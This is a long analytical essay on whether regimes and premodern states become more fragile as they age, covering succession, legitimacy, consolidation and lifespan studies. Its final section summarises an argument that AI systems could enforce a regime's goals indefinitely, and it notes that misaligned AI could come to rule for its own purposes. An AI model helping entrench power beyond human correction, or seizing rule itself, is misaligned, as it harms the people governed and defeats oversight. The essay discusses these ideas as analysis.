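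Mao's heirs fared badly too. Liu Shaoqi died in custody in 1969. Lin Biao, whom the party's constitution named as Mao's successor, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Within a month of Mao's death, other leaders arrested his widow and her allies, and Deng soon pushed aside Hua Guofeng, Mao's last chosen heir. But the party kept power throughout. A disputed succession after Xi could similarly end many careers without ending the regime.

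It is unclear from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures how likely that is. China has a strong party, which points toward the 6% rate of collapse, but Xi has concentrated power in himself, which points toward the 22% rate.

### Whether the danger grows with age

Succession largely fails to explain why regimes might grow more fragile with age, because one handover doesn't necessarily make the next more dangerous. Kokkonen and Sundell included a measure of each state's age in their models and found that it was unrelated to the risk of deposition. They also found that primogeniture at first made foreign enemies more likely to depose a king, then became an advantage after 200 to 300 years.

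The first handover may well be the riskiest, because nobody yet knows whether the rules will hold. Each peaceful handover gives people more reason to expect another. Suppose a regime has a 22% chance of collapse at its first handover and a 6% chance at each later one. It then has a 45% chance of surviving ten handovers, compared with 35% if the risk were always 10%. But the 22% and 6% rates come from different kinds of regime, and no one has measured them in the same regime as it grew older. Later handovers would also look safer if regimes with bad rules collapsed early.

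Succession is more strongly linked to regime failure than slow growth or a crowded elite is. Guinea's regime fell within days of its leader's death. Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* gives the Inca Empire as the most spectacular example. Two brothers were fighting over the throne when Francisco Pizarro invaded in 1531, and he exploited their war.

A regime can also reduce the risk without ending itself. France, England and Sweden all switched to primogeniture and remained monarchies. But the improvement may not last, because a later ruler can abandon a good succession rule, as happened in China.

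Succession is therefore mainly a recurring risk, but the risk could grow as a regime ages if the number of claimants grew. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passes among brothers before it reaches their sons. If every prince has two surviving sons, the founder has two male descendants in the first generation and 32 in the fifth, and many of them may have a claim. Heirs can also be older with each succession. The sons of Saudi Arabia's founder have ruled in turn since 1953, and the latest, Salman, became king in 2015 at 79. He has since made his own son crown prince, which would limit the problem if the rest of the family accepts it.

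Older rulers die sooner, so handovers come more often. Three Soviet leaders died within 28 months after the country's elite had aged together. With a 6% risk at each handover, three carry a combined risk of 17%. *The Changing of the Guard* (Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues) finds that civil war over succession is more likely overall in some relatively democratic systems than in some autocracies, mainly because democracies change leaders more often. Risk would accumulate in the same way for a regime that regularly replaced the AI models enforcing its rules, if each replacement carried some risk.

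Finally, a long reign can make the next handover more dangerous. A ruler who stays for decades has time to remove rivals, weaken the party and fill the top posts with loyalists who could not govern without him. This danger grows with the ruler's time in office, and a successor can reverse it by restoring the old rules. It grows with the regime's age only if successors leave the damage in place and add to it, so that each handover starts with fewer working rules than the last.

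## The view that belief in a regime's right to rule wears out

Legitimacy is the belief that a regime has a right to rule. It differs from popularity, because people may dislike a government's decisions and still think it is entitled to make them. It also differs from fear, which can make people obey a government they consider illegitimate. A successor can inherit the founder's office, army and party without inheriting the respect people had for the founder. If legitimacy fades as a regime ages, the regime has to rely more on force and payment, and it may fall quickly when those run short.

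The belief has different effects depending on who holds it. Subjects who think a regime is legitimate pay taxes and obey laws when nobody is watching, while officials who think so will carry out dangerous or shameful orders. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluks "like men, by their opinion." A regime can therefore survive long after its subjects stop believing in it, provided its soldiers still believe in it or, perhaps, are machines.

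### How a founder's charisma becomes routine

The German sociologist Max Weber, whose *Economy and Society* appeared after his death in 1920, asked why people accept a ruler's authority. Some follow tradition and obey the family their grandparents obeyed. Others accept a body of law and obey whoever holds office under it. Still others follow a leader because they think he has extraordinary gifts, which Weber called charisma.

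Charisma is the least stable basis for authority, because the leader has to keep proving that he has it. A general who keeps losing battles soon loses his followers. Since charisma belongs to one person, his followers lose their reason to obey when he dies. They still want the movement to continue, because their posts and incomes depend on it, so they look for a way to pass on his authority. Weber called this process the routinization of charisma. They may search for a successor who shows certain signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama, or accept the person the founder named. They may decide that charisma runs in his family, or that it belongs to the office and passes on through a ceremony such as a coronation. If this works, authority comes to rest on tradition or law, and even a mediocre successor can keep it.

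Iran went through this change in 1989, when authority moved from the person to the office. Ruhollah Khomeini had led the revolution and was among the highest religious authorities in Shia Islam. His successor, Ali Khamenei, was a middle-ranking cleric, so the regime amended its constitution to let someone of that rank become supreme leader. When Khamenei's son took over in 2026, heredity played a part as well, which is awkward for a republic that began by overthrowing a monarchy.

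Weber's account implies a dangerous period after the founder's death rather than a steady decline, and a regime that survives it may be safer afterwards. He also thought that a ruler with a strong enough armed staff could do without his subjects' belief, but would still need some basis for his authority over the staff. Belief will therefore wear out with age only if something keeps eroding it, and the erosion will probably matter most among the regime's own staff.

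### When the founding generation dies

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, describe this kind of erosion in regimes that began with a social revolution. They define a social revolution as a violent overthrow from below, with mass mobilization and the collapse of the old state, that leads to a rapid transformation of society. Of 355 autocracies since 1900, they found 20 whose leaders had seized power from outside the state and then tried to remake society by force. These include the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Iran and a Hungarian government that lasted about four months in 1919.

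Revolutionary regimes last unusually long. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) puts their average at nearly 40 years, compared with 15 for other autocracies. By Levitsky and Way's count, 71% survived at least 30 years, against 19% of the others, which corresponds to average hazards of about 1.1% and 5.5% a year. Strong ruling parties, which revolutionary regimes tend to have, explain part of the gap, but even among party-based autocracies, those with revolutionary origins were less than half as likely to collapse in a given year.

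Levitsky and Way attribute this durability mainly to war. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war, and military defeat destroyed four of the new regimes early. The regimes that survived usually came out of war with a united leadership, an army that the ruling party had built from scratch, and few remaining rival organizations. Their subjects' belief plays little part in this explanation. The leaders' belief matters more because it led them to take risks that more calculating politicians would have avoided, and the resulting danger kept them united.

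These strengths fade at different speeds. Unity among the leaders fades first, as threats recede and the founders die. Ambition and patronage replace conviction, and the regime attracts what Caplan calls "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists" in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. Surveillance hardly weakens, because informers don't need a revolutionary past. But Levitsky and Way think younger commanders, who never fought for the regime, are less willing to fire on a crowd.

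In 1989 China still had veterans of the Long March, the Communists' retreat across the country in the 1930s. Almost all of them saw the Tiananmen Square protests as a fight for the regime's survival, and they helped unite the party behind the crackdown. The Soviet founders were long dead by then. Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, which found that violent repression of protests fell sharply in the mid-1960s, once that generation was gone. In the late 1980s Soviet leaders had trouble getting the armed services to act against demonstrators.

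The contrast is suggestive, but the Soviet regime lasted about 25 years after its repression declined. Levitsky and Way also found little evidence of military disloyalty in aging revolutionary regimes. Reluctance to shoot seems to weaken a regime only when large crowds appear.

Levitsky and Way list when each of the 20 regimes began and ended, which allows a rough check on whether older regimes fail more often. The table runs to 2022, when nine of the regimes were still in power.

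| Age of the regime | Failures | Years of rule at that age | Failures per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 6 | 313 | 1.9 |
| 20 to 39 | 1 | 242 | 0.4 |
| 40 and over | 4 | 212 | 1.9 |

The hazard is high at first, drops, and rises again at about the age when most founders have died. However, three of the four late failures (Albania, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union) came in 1990 and 1991, when the Cold War was ending, so a fairer test compares old and young regimes over those years. Three of the five revolutionary regimes that were at least 40 years old at the end of 1989 had fallen by the end of 1991, compared with one of the eight younger ones, Nicaragua's. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, and all three of the old regimes that fell were in Europe. This is weak evidence of aging, though it is in the direction that Levitsky and Way expect.

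### Unmet promises and better lives elsewhere

A regime that justifies itself by promising prosperity gives people a way to check its claim. In its 1961 program, the Soviet Communist Party promised that Soviet output per person would overtake America's by 1970 and that a communist society would largely exist by 1980. Such promises don't hurt the regime while the deadline is far off, so disappointment can grow as the regime ages. Soviet growth slowed markedly as 1980 approached.

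But disappointed people do not necessarily rebel. The economist Timur Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 in which David Snyder and Charles Tilly found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. North Korea's survival through famine fits that result.

People may also lose faith in a regime when they learn how others live. Kuran suggests that television could have this effect by showing viewers how other societies are governed. East Germany is an unusually good test because most of the country could receive West German television, but the area around Dresden mostly could not. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference and surveys that the regime had kept secret, and found that East Germans who watched Western television were more satisfied with their own regime, apparently because they watched it mainly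 for entertainment.

Satisfied viewers may still have envied the West, and television was only one way to learn about it. But the result is a reason not to assume that seeing richer countries undermines belief in a regime's right to rule. The comparison also depends as much on the neighbors as on the regime, so an old regime surrounded by poorer countries would gain from it.

### How support can vanish before anyone notices

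In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and judged the shah's position very secure. He fled 16 months later. Even Khomeini privately doubted that the shah would fall, and in December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) attributes such surprises to preference falsification, his term for people pretending to support a government they dislike as long as the opposition looks weak.

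In his model, each person's private view x runs from 0, full support for the regime, to 1, full support for the opposition. She expects a share S of society to side with the opposition in public. She joins it herself if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and with the regime, such as friendship, safety or a job. Each grows with the size of the side that offers it. N is the satisfaction of expressing a view close to one's own. The formula omits the benefits of a change of regime because one person has almost no influence over whether it happens.

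Everyone therefore has a point at which the opposition looks large enough to join. The University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a course page on Kuran's work, calls this point a threshold. Suppose a town has ten people, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before she joins. One person always protests. The invented thresholds below fall over 30 years as people lose faith in the regime.

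| | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, never, never, never | 1 |
| Year 40 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |

An observer would see one protester in both years and conclude that nothing had changed. Now suppose the police insult the second person, and her threshold drops to 1. In year 10 she joins the protest and nobody follows, so the total is two. In year 40 her arrival brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine people are in the street. A small shock that was harmless to the young regime is fatal to the old one, so this would be aging in the strict sense.

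Kuran gives more weight to a lieutenant stationed in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. He also shows that private discontent alone cannot start a revolution, however far it spreads. Something must also change the rewards for taking sides, or convince people that the opposition is larger than they thought.

Kuran's 1991 paper *Now out of Never* later applied the argument to the eastern European revolutions of 1989. On October 9 of that year, thousands of people gathered in Leipzig. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group had organized them and the authorities did not attempt a crackdown. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and students in Prague demonstrated just over a week after that. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* dates the end of one-party rule in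 Czechoslovakia to that November.

Historians disagree about whose loss of belief mattered. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* that the communist establishment brought down its own system, and that outside Poland the organized opposition was largely a fiction. He likens East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books criticizes this argument as strident revisionism. Kuran's model is consistent with either view because officials have thresholds too. A policeman who expects his colleagues to stand aside has less reason to shoot.

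That flexibility is also a weakness, because if hidden discontent can make any quiet regime fragile, nobody can easily show that a particular one is sound. Kuran argues that such revolutions will look inevitable only in hindsight. The model also includes nothing that makes thresholds fall as a regime ages. It explains why a loss of belief could go unseen for decades, but not what causes the loss.

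### How age can strengthen belief

Hume wrote that "antiquity always begets the opinion of right." People who have grown up under a regime may take it for granted, and Weber's traditional authority depends on this kind of habit. Generational change removes a regime's most devoted supporters, but it also removes the people who fought against it and those who remember an alternative.

Long rule can discourage defection even without changing anyone's belief in the regime's right to rule. Levitsky and Way note that decades in power can convince members of the elite that the ruling party cannot lose, which in Kuran's terms keeps their thresholds for defecting high. But this expectation of victory is a weaker protection than real belief in the right to rule, because one visible defeat can destroy it.

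A regime can also find a new justification when the old one fades. After Mao's death in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party spoke less of class struggle and relied more on economic growth and national pride. Levitsky and Way expect such a shift, since growth matters more to a ruling party as its founding zeal disappears. The change has kept the party in power for decades, but it also means that a long slump could do more damage now than in 1955.

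There is little direct evidence on whether belief falls as regimes age. Surveys in a dictatorship are hard to trust, because someone who hides her opinions from her neighbors may well hide them from an interviewer. The clearest cross-national result concerns democracies. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, in *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (2015), used surveys from about 100 countries and found that people supported democracy more strongly the longer they had lived under it. That is the opposite of wearing out, though it may not hold in autocracies.

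Some of the most useful evidence from an autocracy comes from confidential surveys by East Germany's own youth research institute. Young people's attachment to the state rose and fell during the 1970s and early 1980s, then dropped steeply in the last few years before 1989. If belief had been wearing out as the regime aged, a longer and steadier decline would have been more likely. The timing suggests that people were reacting to events, including Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms, which East Germany's leaders refused to copy.

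### Whether fading belief makes a regime age

A regime loses most of its founders within about 40 to 60 years. If nothing else changed, its risk of collapse in any given year would rise during those decades and then level off, because few founders would remain. Broken promises can accumulate for longer, but the habit of obedience also grows stronger over the same years, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

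Loss of belief is much more strongly linked to regime failure when it occurs among officials than among subjects. Millions of people can despise a regime for decades without endangering it if each expects the others to stay at home. When crowds do form, the regime's survival may depend on whether a few thousand soldiers and police officers are willing to use force. Levitsky and Way name Serbia in 2000 and Egypt and Tunisia in 2011 among the autocracies that collapsed because the government could not or would not keep up the repression. None of these regimes came from a social revolution, so their collapse is not evidence that a loss of founding zeal was to blame.

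China's change of justification suggests that belief in a regime's right to rule can sometimes be restored without a change of regime. A new foreign threat may also help, because it recreates the siege mentality that held the founders together. Levitsky and Way observe that unity eroded more slowly where outside threats lasted for decades, as in Cuba and Iran.

Trying to restore belief through honesty is riskier. Gorbachev allowed open criticism partly to renew faith in the Soviet system, but the criticism let citizens discover how many others shared their doubts. In Kuran's model, that discovery is enough to start a revolution once private support is gone. A ruler can't easily tell beforehand whether it is gone, because the people he would have to ask have been pretending to support the regime.

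## Whether old regimes really fail more often than young ones

There are good reasons for the consolidation view, which is that a regime is in most danger at the start and becomes safer with age. A new ruler does not know which generals will obey him, and the rivals he narrowly beat still have followers. Thirty years later those rivals are dead, in exile or on his payroll, the police have files on everyone who matters, and most people cannot remember another government.

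### How dictators consolidate power

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik models the early danger as a conflict between a dictator and his ruling coalition, the officers, ministers and party bosses whose support he needs. The dictator tries to gain power at their expense, for example by putting his own man in charge of the secret police. They can threaten a coup to stop him, but they often cannot tell what he is doing, and they may die if a coup fails, so they let some of his moves pass. Each move that succeeds makes a coup harder. Some dictators fall during this contested phase, while others become what Svolik calls established, meaning that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them.

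Suppose each grab for power carries a 10% chance of a successful coup, and a dictator who survives five grabs is safe from coups. He has a 59% chance of surviving all five and becoming established. His own risk of being overthrown falls at that point, which is different from the average risk across rulers falling because weak ones drop out.

Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* examines when dictators make these moves, using data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. The results support the idea that dictators consolidate power just after a coup or a failed coup, when the elite is temporarily too disorganized to resist. An early failed attempt to remove a dictator may therefore leave him safer.

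Much of this protects the leader rather than the regime. His personal hold over the generals ends when he is gone, but a successor can inherit the party, the police and a country without organized rivals. Most regimes survive a dictator's natural death in office.

The longest record of rulers is harder to interpret. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, however long the emperor had already ruled. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, which implies that a reign had about a 6.7% chance of ending in any given year. But an emperor's risk of dying from illness or old age must have risen during his reign. If the total risk stayed level, the risk from coups, revolts and invasions probably fell, as Svolik's account predicts.

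Consolidation could also be dangerous in itself. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, built a game in which factions pool their resources and share them out according to influence. Influential factions get more, which makes them more influential still. A faction that rebels loses resources but gains political standing. For long periods, occasional rebellions do no harm. Eventually so many factions are weak that one rebellion makes it worthwhile for the next faction to rebel, and the state falls apart when its leader is most powerful. Failed revolts make a later collapse more likely because they mainly weaken the poorer factions that stayed loyal. The game shows that a ruler can eliminate his rivals at court while creating many more enemies outside it, but Lawson and Oak did not fit it to data, and they chose historical examples that resembled it.

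### The lifespans of premodern states

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt so far to measure whether states become more likely to fail as they age. It covers 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, drawn from Kemp's MOROS dataset, and 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The paper uses survival analysis to compare the recorded lifespans with those that different hazard curves would produce.

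If a state's risk of ending did not change with age, and states lasted 200 years on average, about 22% of them would end within 50 years. The two datasets contain fewer early endings than a constant risk would produce. Scheffer and colleagues got the best fit from a risk that starts low, rises steeply for about two centuries and then stays level.

A state's risk of failing rises with age only until 200 years, so a 400-year-old state is in no more danger than a 200-year-old one, and a few states lasted for millennia. The headline of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading, although the article does quote the researchers' conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth".

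The result held up in several checks. Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the rise remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also used both early and late estimates for disputed dates. Washington State University reports a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China. However, the agreement between the two datasets is weaker evidence because Kemp built MOROS partly from Seshat.

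Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the rise: environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and extractive institutions, which let a few people live off everyone else. Kemp adds conflict within the elite, and disease and violence in crowded cities. The study does not test these causes against one another, and could not have done so with only founding and end dates.

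### The short-lived states that may be missing

A state that collapsed after 15 years may have left no palace for archaeologists to find. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that if enough such states are missing from the record, young states will look safer than they were. Historians may also classify a brief state as an uprising or an interlude, as they might with the English Commonwealth, which lasted 11 years. Researchers mostly sampled Seshat's data at 100-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could easily be left out of the data.

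Wand assumed that the true hazard never changes and that the chance of a state entering the data rises with its lifespan t, according to

p(t) = 1 − exp(−kt)

where k sets how quickly the chance of being recorded approaches certainty. The table uses invented values: a true hazard of 0.5% a year and k = 0.01.

| Age | Chance that a state ending at this age is in the data | True yearly hazard | Hazard that a researcher would find |
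|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

The last column rises for about two centuries and then nearly levels off, although none of these states grew more fragile with age. This pattern appears with only a third of all states missing.

When Wand fitted this model to MOROS, it did almost as well as the aging model. They differed by about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, which favors aging by odds of only about 1.7 to 1. The gap was somewhat larger for Seshat. It is therefore very hard to tell from lifespans alone whether states age or historians overlook the short-lived ones. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, and nobody knows how many states are missing from the data.

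MOROS's inclusion rules make the problem worse. Kemp required a state to have institutions that could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its founder died would probably fail that test, even though it is the kind of early failure the consolidation view predicts. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, but these included long-lived ones such as the Papal States, so leaving them out could have shifted the curve in either direction.

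### Slower recovery before a collapse

Another way to look for aging is to follow one society over time and see whether it takes longer to recover from shocks. This avoids the problem of missing states. The idea comes from the study of tipping points, where many systems recover more slowly as they approach a sudden change, a pattern called critical slowing down.

A simple equation shows what to look for. Let x be how far some activity, such as building, is from its normal level:

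x next year = a × x this year + a new shock

If a is 0.5, half the effect of a bad harvest is gone after one year, but if a is 0.9, losing half takes nearly seven years. Because each shock lasts longer when a is higher, one year resembles the next more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. The effects of successive shocks also add up, so the variance of x is about four times as large when a is 0.9, even though the shocks themselves are the same size.

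Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for both signs among the maize farmers of the American Southwest between about AD 500 and 1300. Tree rings in old building timbers show the year people felled each tree, so the researchers used the number felled each year to measure construction. Rings also record rainfall and temperature, which they used to estimate how much land could grow maize.

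Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five transformations studied. In 1,000 randomized versions of the data, rises in autocorrelation as consistent as these were very rare (p = 0.0038). Bad weather could not explain most of the transformations. Two of the periods ended when maize was growing poorly, but the same societies had survived worse years before, which suggests they had become more fragile.

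The exception was the last and most dramatic transformation, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The signs of slowing were erratic beforehand, and the departure coincided with a severe climatic downturn.

According to the BBC article, populations of early farmers in Neolithic Europe also recovered more slowly from shocks just before they collapsed. The Pueblo crises came around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. They were 195 years apart on average, which is close to the two centuries in the study of states.

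This is better evidence of growing fragility than the lifespans are, but it comes from farming societies that had no central state, and tree felling is an indirect measure of social trouble. The researchers looked back from the known end of each period, so they could not say how often a society slows down in this way and then recovers, and a ruler who saw the same signs would not know whether collapse was likely.

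### Two studies that found a constant risk

Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study covered 42 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that a 20-year-old empire was as likely to end as a 200-year-old one. Kemp objects that Arbesman left out some empires from that period and all later ones. The sample was also too small to show whether the risk changes with age. If every empire had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, about nine of 42 would end in their first 50 years. If young empires were half as likely to end, about five would. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by two or three.

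Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with a much larger database and again found the exponential distribution that a constant hazard produces, so sample size does not explain the newer result. The typical lifetime was 300 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.33% a year. If short-lived empires are missing from this database too, the true hazard may even have fallen with age.

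Ciliberti also tracked the size of empires. Long-lived empires shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives, whereas short-lived ones stayed close to their maximum size. Both kinds collapsed suddenly, while still about as large as their own historical average. So an old empire might shrink somewhat before it fell, but an observer could not have judged the danger from its size.

None of the studies by Arbesman, Ciliberti, and Scheffer and colleagues found that a 500-year-old state was in greater danger than a 250-year-old one. They disagree about the first two centuries of a state's life, where states missing from the data matter most.

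### Modern collapses without a slow drift

In *Candidacy and Trigger*, Sestak (2026) compared 29 collapses between 1979 and 2021 with 60 snapshots of countries that stayed stable. A statistical classifier used data on markets, debt, inequality, health and government to tell the two groups apart. It would rank a country heading for collapse as riskier than a stable one about 91% of the time.

Most of the warning signs were already present ten years before the collapse. The countries that later collapsed had more corrupt and less effective governments, and their private credit and foreign debt also differed from those of other countries. Government debt worsened only about three years before the collapse, and the balance of trade and other foreign payments only about two years before.

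Sestak then tested whether these countries had been drifting toward failure, and found no sign of it. They started the decade more unequal than the stable countries but did not become more so. A measure of how far technology had outrun schooling did not predict rising inequality. Autocorrelation and variance were slightly lower than in the stable countries, the opposite of what happened among the Pueblo. Sestak concludes that long-standing weaknesses determine which countries are at risk and outside shocks determine when they fall.

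The finding about chronic weakness is plausible, but the tests provide little evidence about aging over centuries. They did not include the regime's age as a variable. In the imaginary aging regime whose hazard climbs from 0.1% to 1% over 200 years, the hazard rises by less than 0.05 percentage points in a decade, so a ten-year window would be too short to detect the rise. A country that had grown fragile over a century would also enter the window already showing the kind of chronic weakness that Sestak found. Ten yearly figures on inequality are also too few to measure well how fast a country recovers, and the Pueblo researchers had much longer records.

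"Collapse" also covers many kinds of event in this study. The 29 cases include the Iranian revolution and the end of the Soviet Union, but also South Korea's currency crisis of 1997, the failed coup in Turkey in 2016 and the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia. The classifier did worst on currency crises and coups. Coups are one of the most common ways for an autocracy to end, so the results are least reliable for the cases most relevant to regime failure.

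### Why the studies disagree

In China, the answer depends heavily on what researchers count. Emperors lost power at a constant rate. Dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years, according to Washington State University, which suggests that they became much more fragile in old age. But a study of 22 dynasties, cited by Kemp, found that their lifespans followed a power law, which implies that the risk of collapse fell with age. With only 22 dynasties, a few long ones can change the shape of the curve.

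A state's age when it failed also depends on which dates we choose. If we count the Byzantine Empire from the division of Rome in 395, it lasted 1,058 years until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, or 809 years until crusaders sacked the city in 1204. If we end it with the Arab conquests of the seventh century, it lasted about 250 years. Some states end by conquest, which can happen because a neighbor has grown stronger, even if the state itself is no weaker than before.

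Premodern states and modern autocracies also fail on very different timescales. The empires in Ciliberti's data ended at a rate of about 0.33% a year, whereas autocracies since 1900 that did not begin with a social revolution failed at about 5.5% a year, on Levitsky and Way's figures. Few of these autocracies last 50 years, let alone 200. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African political systems lasted, finds that in some countries but not others, the risk of a system ending was high at first, then levelled off, then rose again. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern scored as seriously or extremely fragile, so it may be typical of weak states rather than of regimes in general.

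The consolidation view and the aging view could both be right. The risk of failure may fall over the first decade or two, while a ruler deals with his rivals, and then rise slowly over the next two centuries. MOROS would miss most of the early drop in risk because it leaves out states that never built lasting institutions. Data on modern autocracies would miss most of the later rise because so few of them last long enough. When a sample mixes strong and weak states, the average risk can also stay level while each state's own risk rises, because the weakest states drop out.

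### Which theory fits a rise that stops at 200 years

If the curve Scheffer and colleagues found is real, its cause must build up for about two centuries and then either stop building up or stop mattering. The theories of aging predict different curves.

| Theory | Expected course of the hazard |
|---|---|
| Interest groups accumulate | Rises quickly, then levels off once most interests have organized |
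| Complexity grows too costly | Keeps rising until the state collapses, simplifies or finds new resources |
| Elites become overcrowded | Peaks every two to three centuries, then falls after the crisis |
| Power changes hands | Jumps at each handover, with no steady rise |
| Belief in the regime fades | Rises for 40 to 60 years as the founders die, then levels off |

Elite overcrowding fits the timing best. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates the Old World. In the simulation, small independent states that began with few people took about 500 years to run out of elite positions and collapse. Their successors inherited larger populations and lasted about 200 years. About 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and neighbors annexed the rest.

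The fit is weaker than the matching numbers make it look. If every state went through a crisis at about 200 years, the hazard should fall afterward for the survivors instead of staying level. It would look level only if the crises came at different ages in different states. Turchin also derived his cycles from some of the same histories that went into Seshat, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

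Olson's theory fits the shape of the curve better, because under it the hazard should level off without any crisis. But the timing depends on how fast groups form, which nobody has measured for ancient states. If 1% of unorganized interests organized each year, 87% would be organized after two centuries. Tainter's theory explains the rise but needs something else to explain why it stops, such as conquests that brought in new wealth or reforms like Byzantium's. Ibn Khaldun's 120 years are too short to match the curve, and regimes lose their founders even sooner.

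Researchers could test the theories against each other in cases where a new regime takes over an old state. The new rulers should start out fragile if costly offices and rules are the cause, but fairly safe if the cause is an overcrowded elite and they have removed the old one. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 and kept much of the Ming dynasty's administration, yet their dynasty lasted until 1912. This is slight evidence against the theory that offices and rules are the cause, but it is only one case, and the Manchus also kept many Ming officials, so they did not fully remove the old elite.

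A proper test would need many such cases, including states that lasted only a few years, with separate founding dates for the regime and the state. It would also need counts for each decade of officials, privileged bodies and candidates for office. China's examination lists might supply some of these. Kemp hopes to add the reasons for each ending to MOROS, and to separate real collapses from mere changes of ruler. Researchers could then at least check whether the old states fell to revolts by disappointed elites, to bankruptcy or to stronger neighbors.

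## The case that AI-run enforcement would stop a regime from aging

Most theories attribute the aging of regimes to human weaknesses. Leaders die, officials look after themselves, and new generations stop believing what their grandparents believed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a regime could give every essential job to AI systems with none of these weaknesses, and could then last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

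The argument has three steps. A regime can store its goals without losing any detail, AI systems can pursue those goals faithfully for as long as the regime wants, and a regime that already dominates the world can stop anyone from overthrowing it. The argument is only that this is technically feasible, and it includes little about how likely anyone is to do it.

They assume AGI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It need not be smarter than that, though making it stable enough might take extra time after its invention. They call the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second because, although they know of no credible objection to it, they cannot show that they have found every way a system's goals might change. They are especially confident that stability could last a few million years on Earth. They think a trillion-year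 society is more likely than not to be possible if it never meets aliens, although the probability they defend most firmly is 20%.

### Storing goals without loss

A written constitution gives little guidance on cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about dilemmas that new technology has created. They propose storing a regime's goals in an AI system instead. The founders would spend a long time teaching the system what they meant, including in odd cases, and then save it. When a dispute arose centuries later, the regime could start up the saved copy and ask it.

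The saved copy is a long string of digits, so the regime can duplicate it exactly. Hardware occasionally corrupts a digit or gets a calculation wrong, and the simplest protection is to have several copies do the same work and accept the majority result. Suppose each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two err together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

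| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong results per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 298 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate about thirtyfold if the errors are independent, but voting cannot correct a flaw that every copy shares. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a trillion-step computation needs about twice as many copies as a million-step one for the same overall chance of error.

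Voting cannot help if all the copies are in one building and an earthquake destroys it, so the regime would also keep copies in distant places and replace any that it lost. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, and it can rebuild a lost site within a day. If the sites fail independently, accidents would destroy all five on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years. That figure would not hold if an enemy attacked all five at once, which is why the argument also needs its third step.

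### Keeping the systems loyal

An exact record of the goal is useless if the AI systems enforcing it pursue a different one. Making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend is called the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had solved it. They think a dominant regime would face an easier version. It could use systems of roughly human ability, and these could be slow and expensive because the regime could ban any competing systems. The systems' goals would not have to match the founders' perfectly either, because a system enforcing a weapons ban can misjudge some borderline cases as long as it stops the flagrant ones. If alignment fails anyway, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to end up ruling for their own purposes, which would also end the regime.

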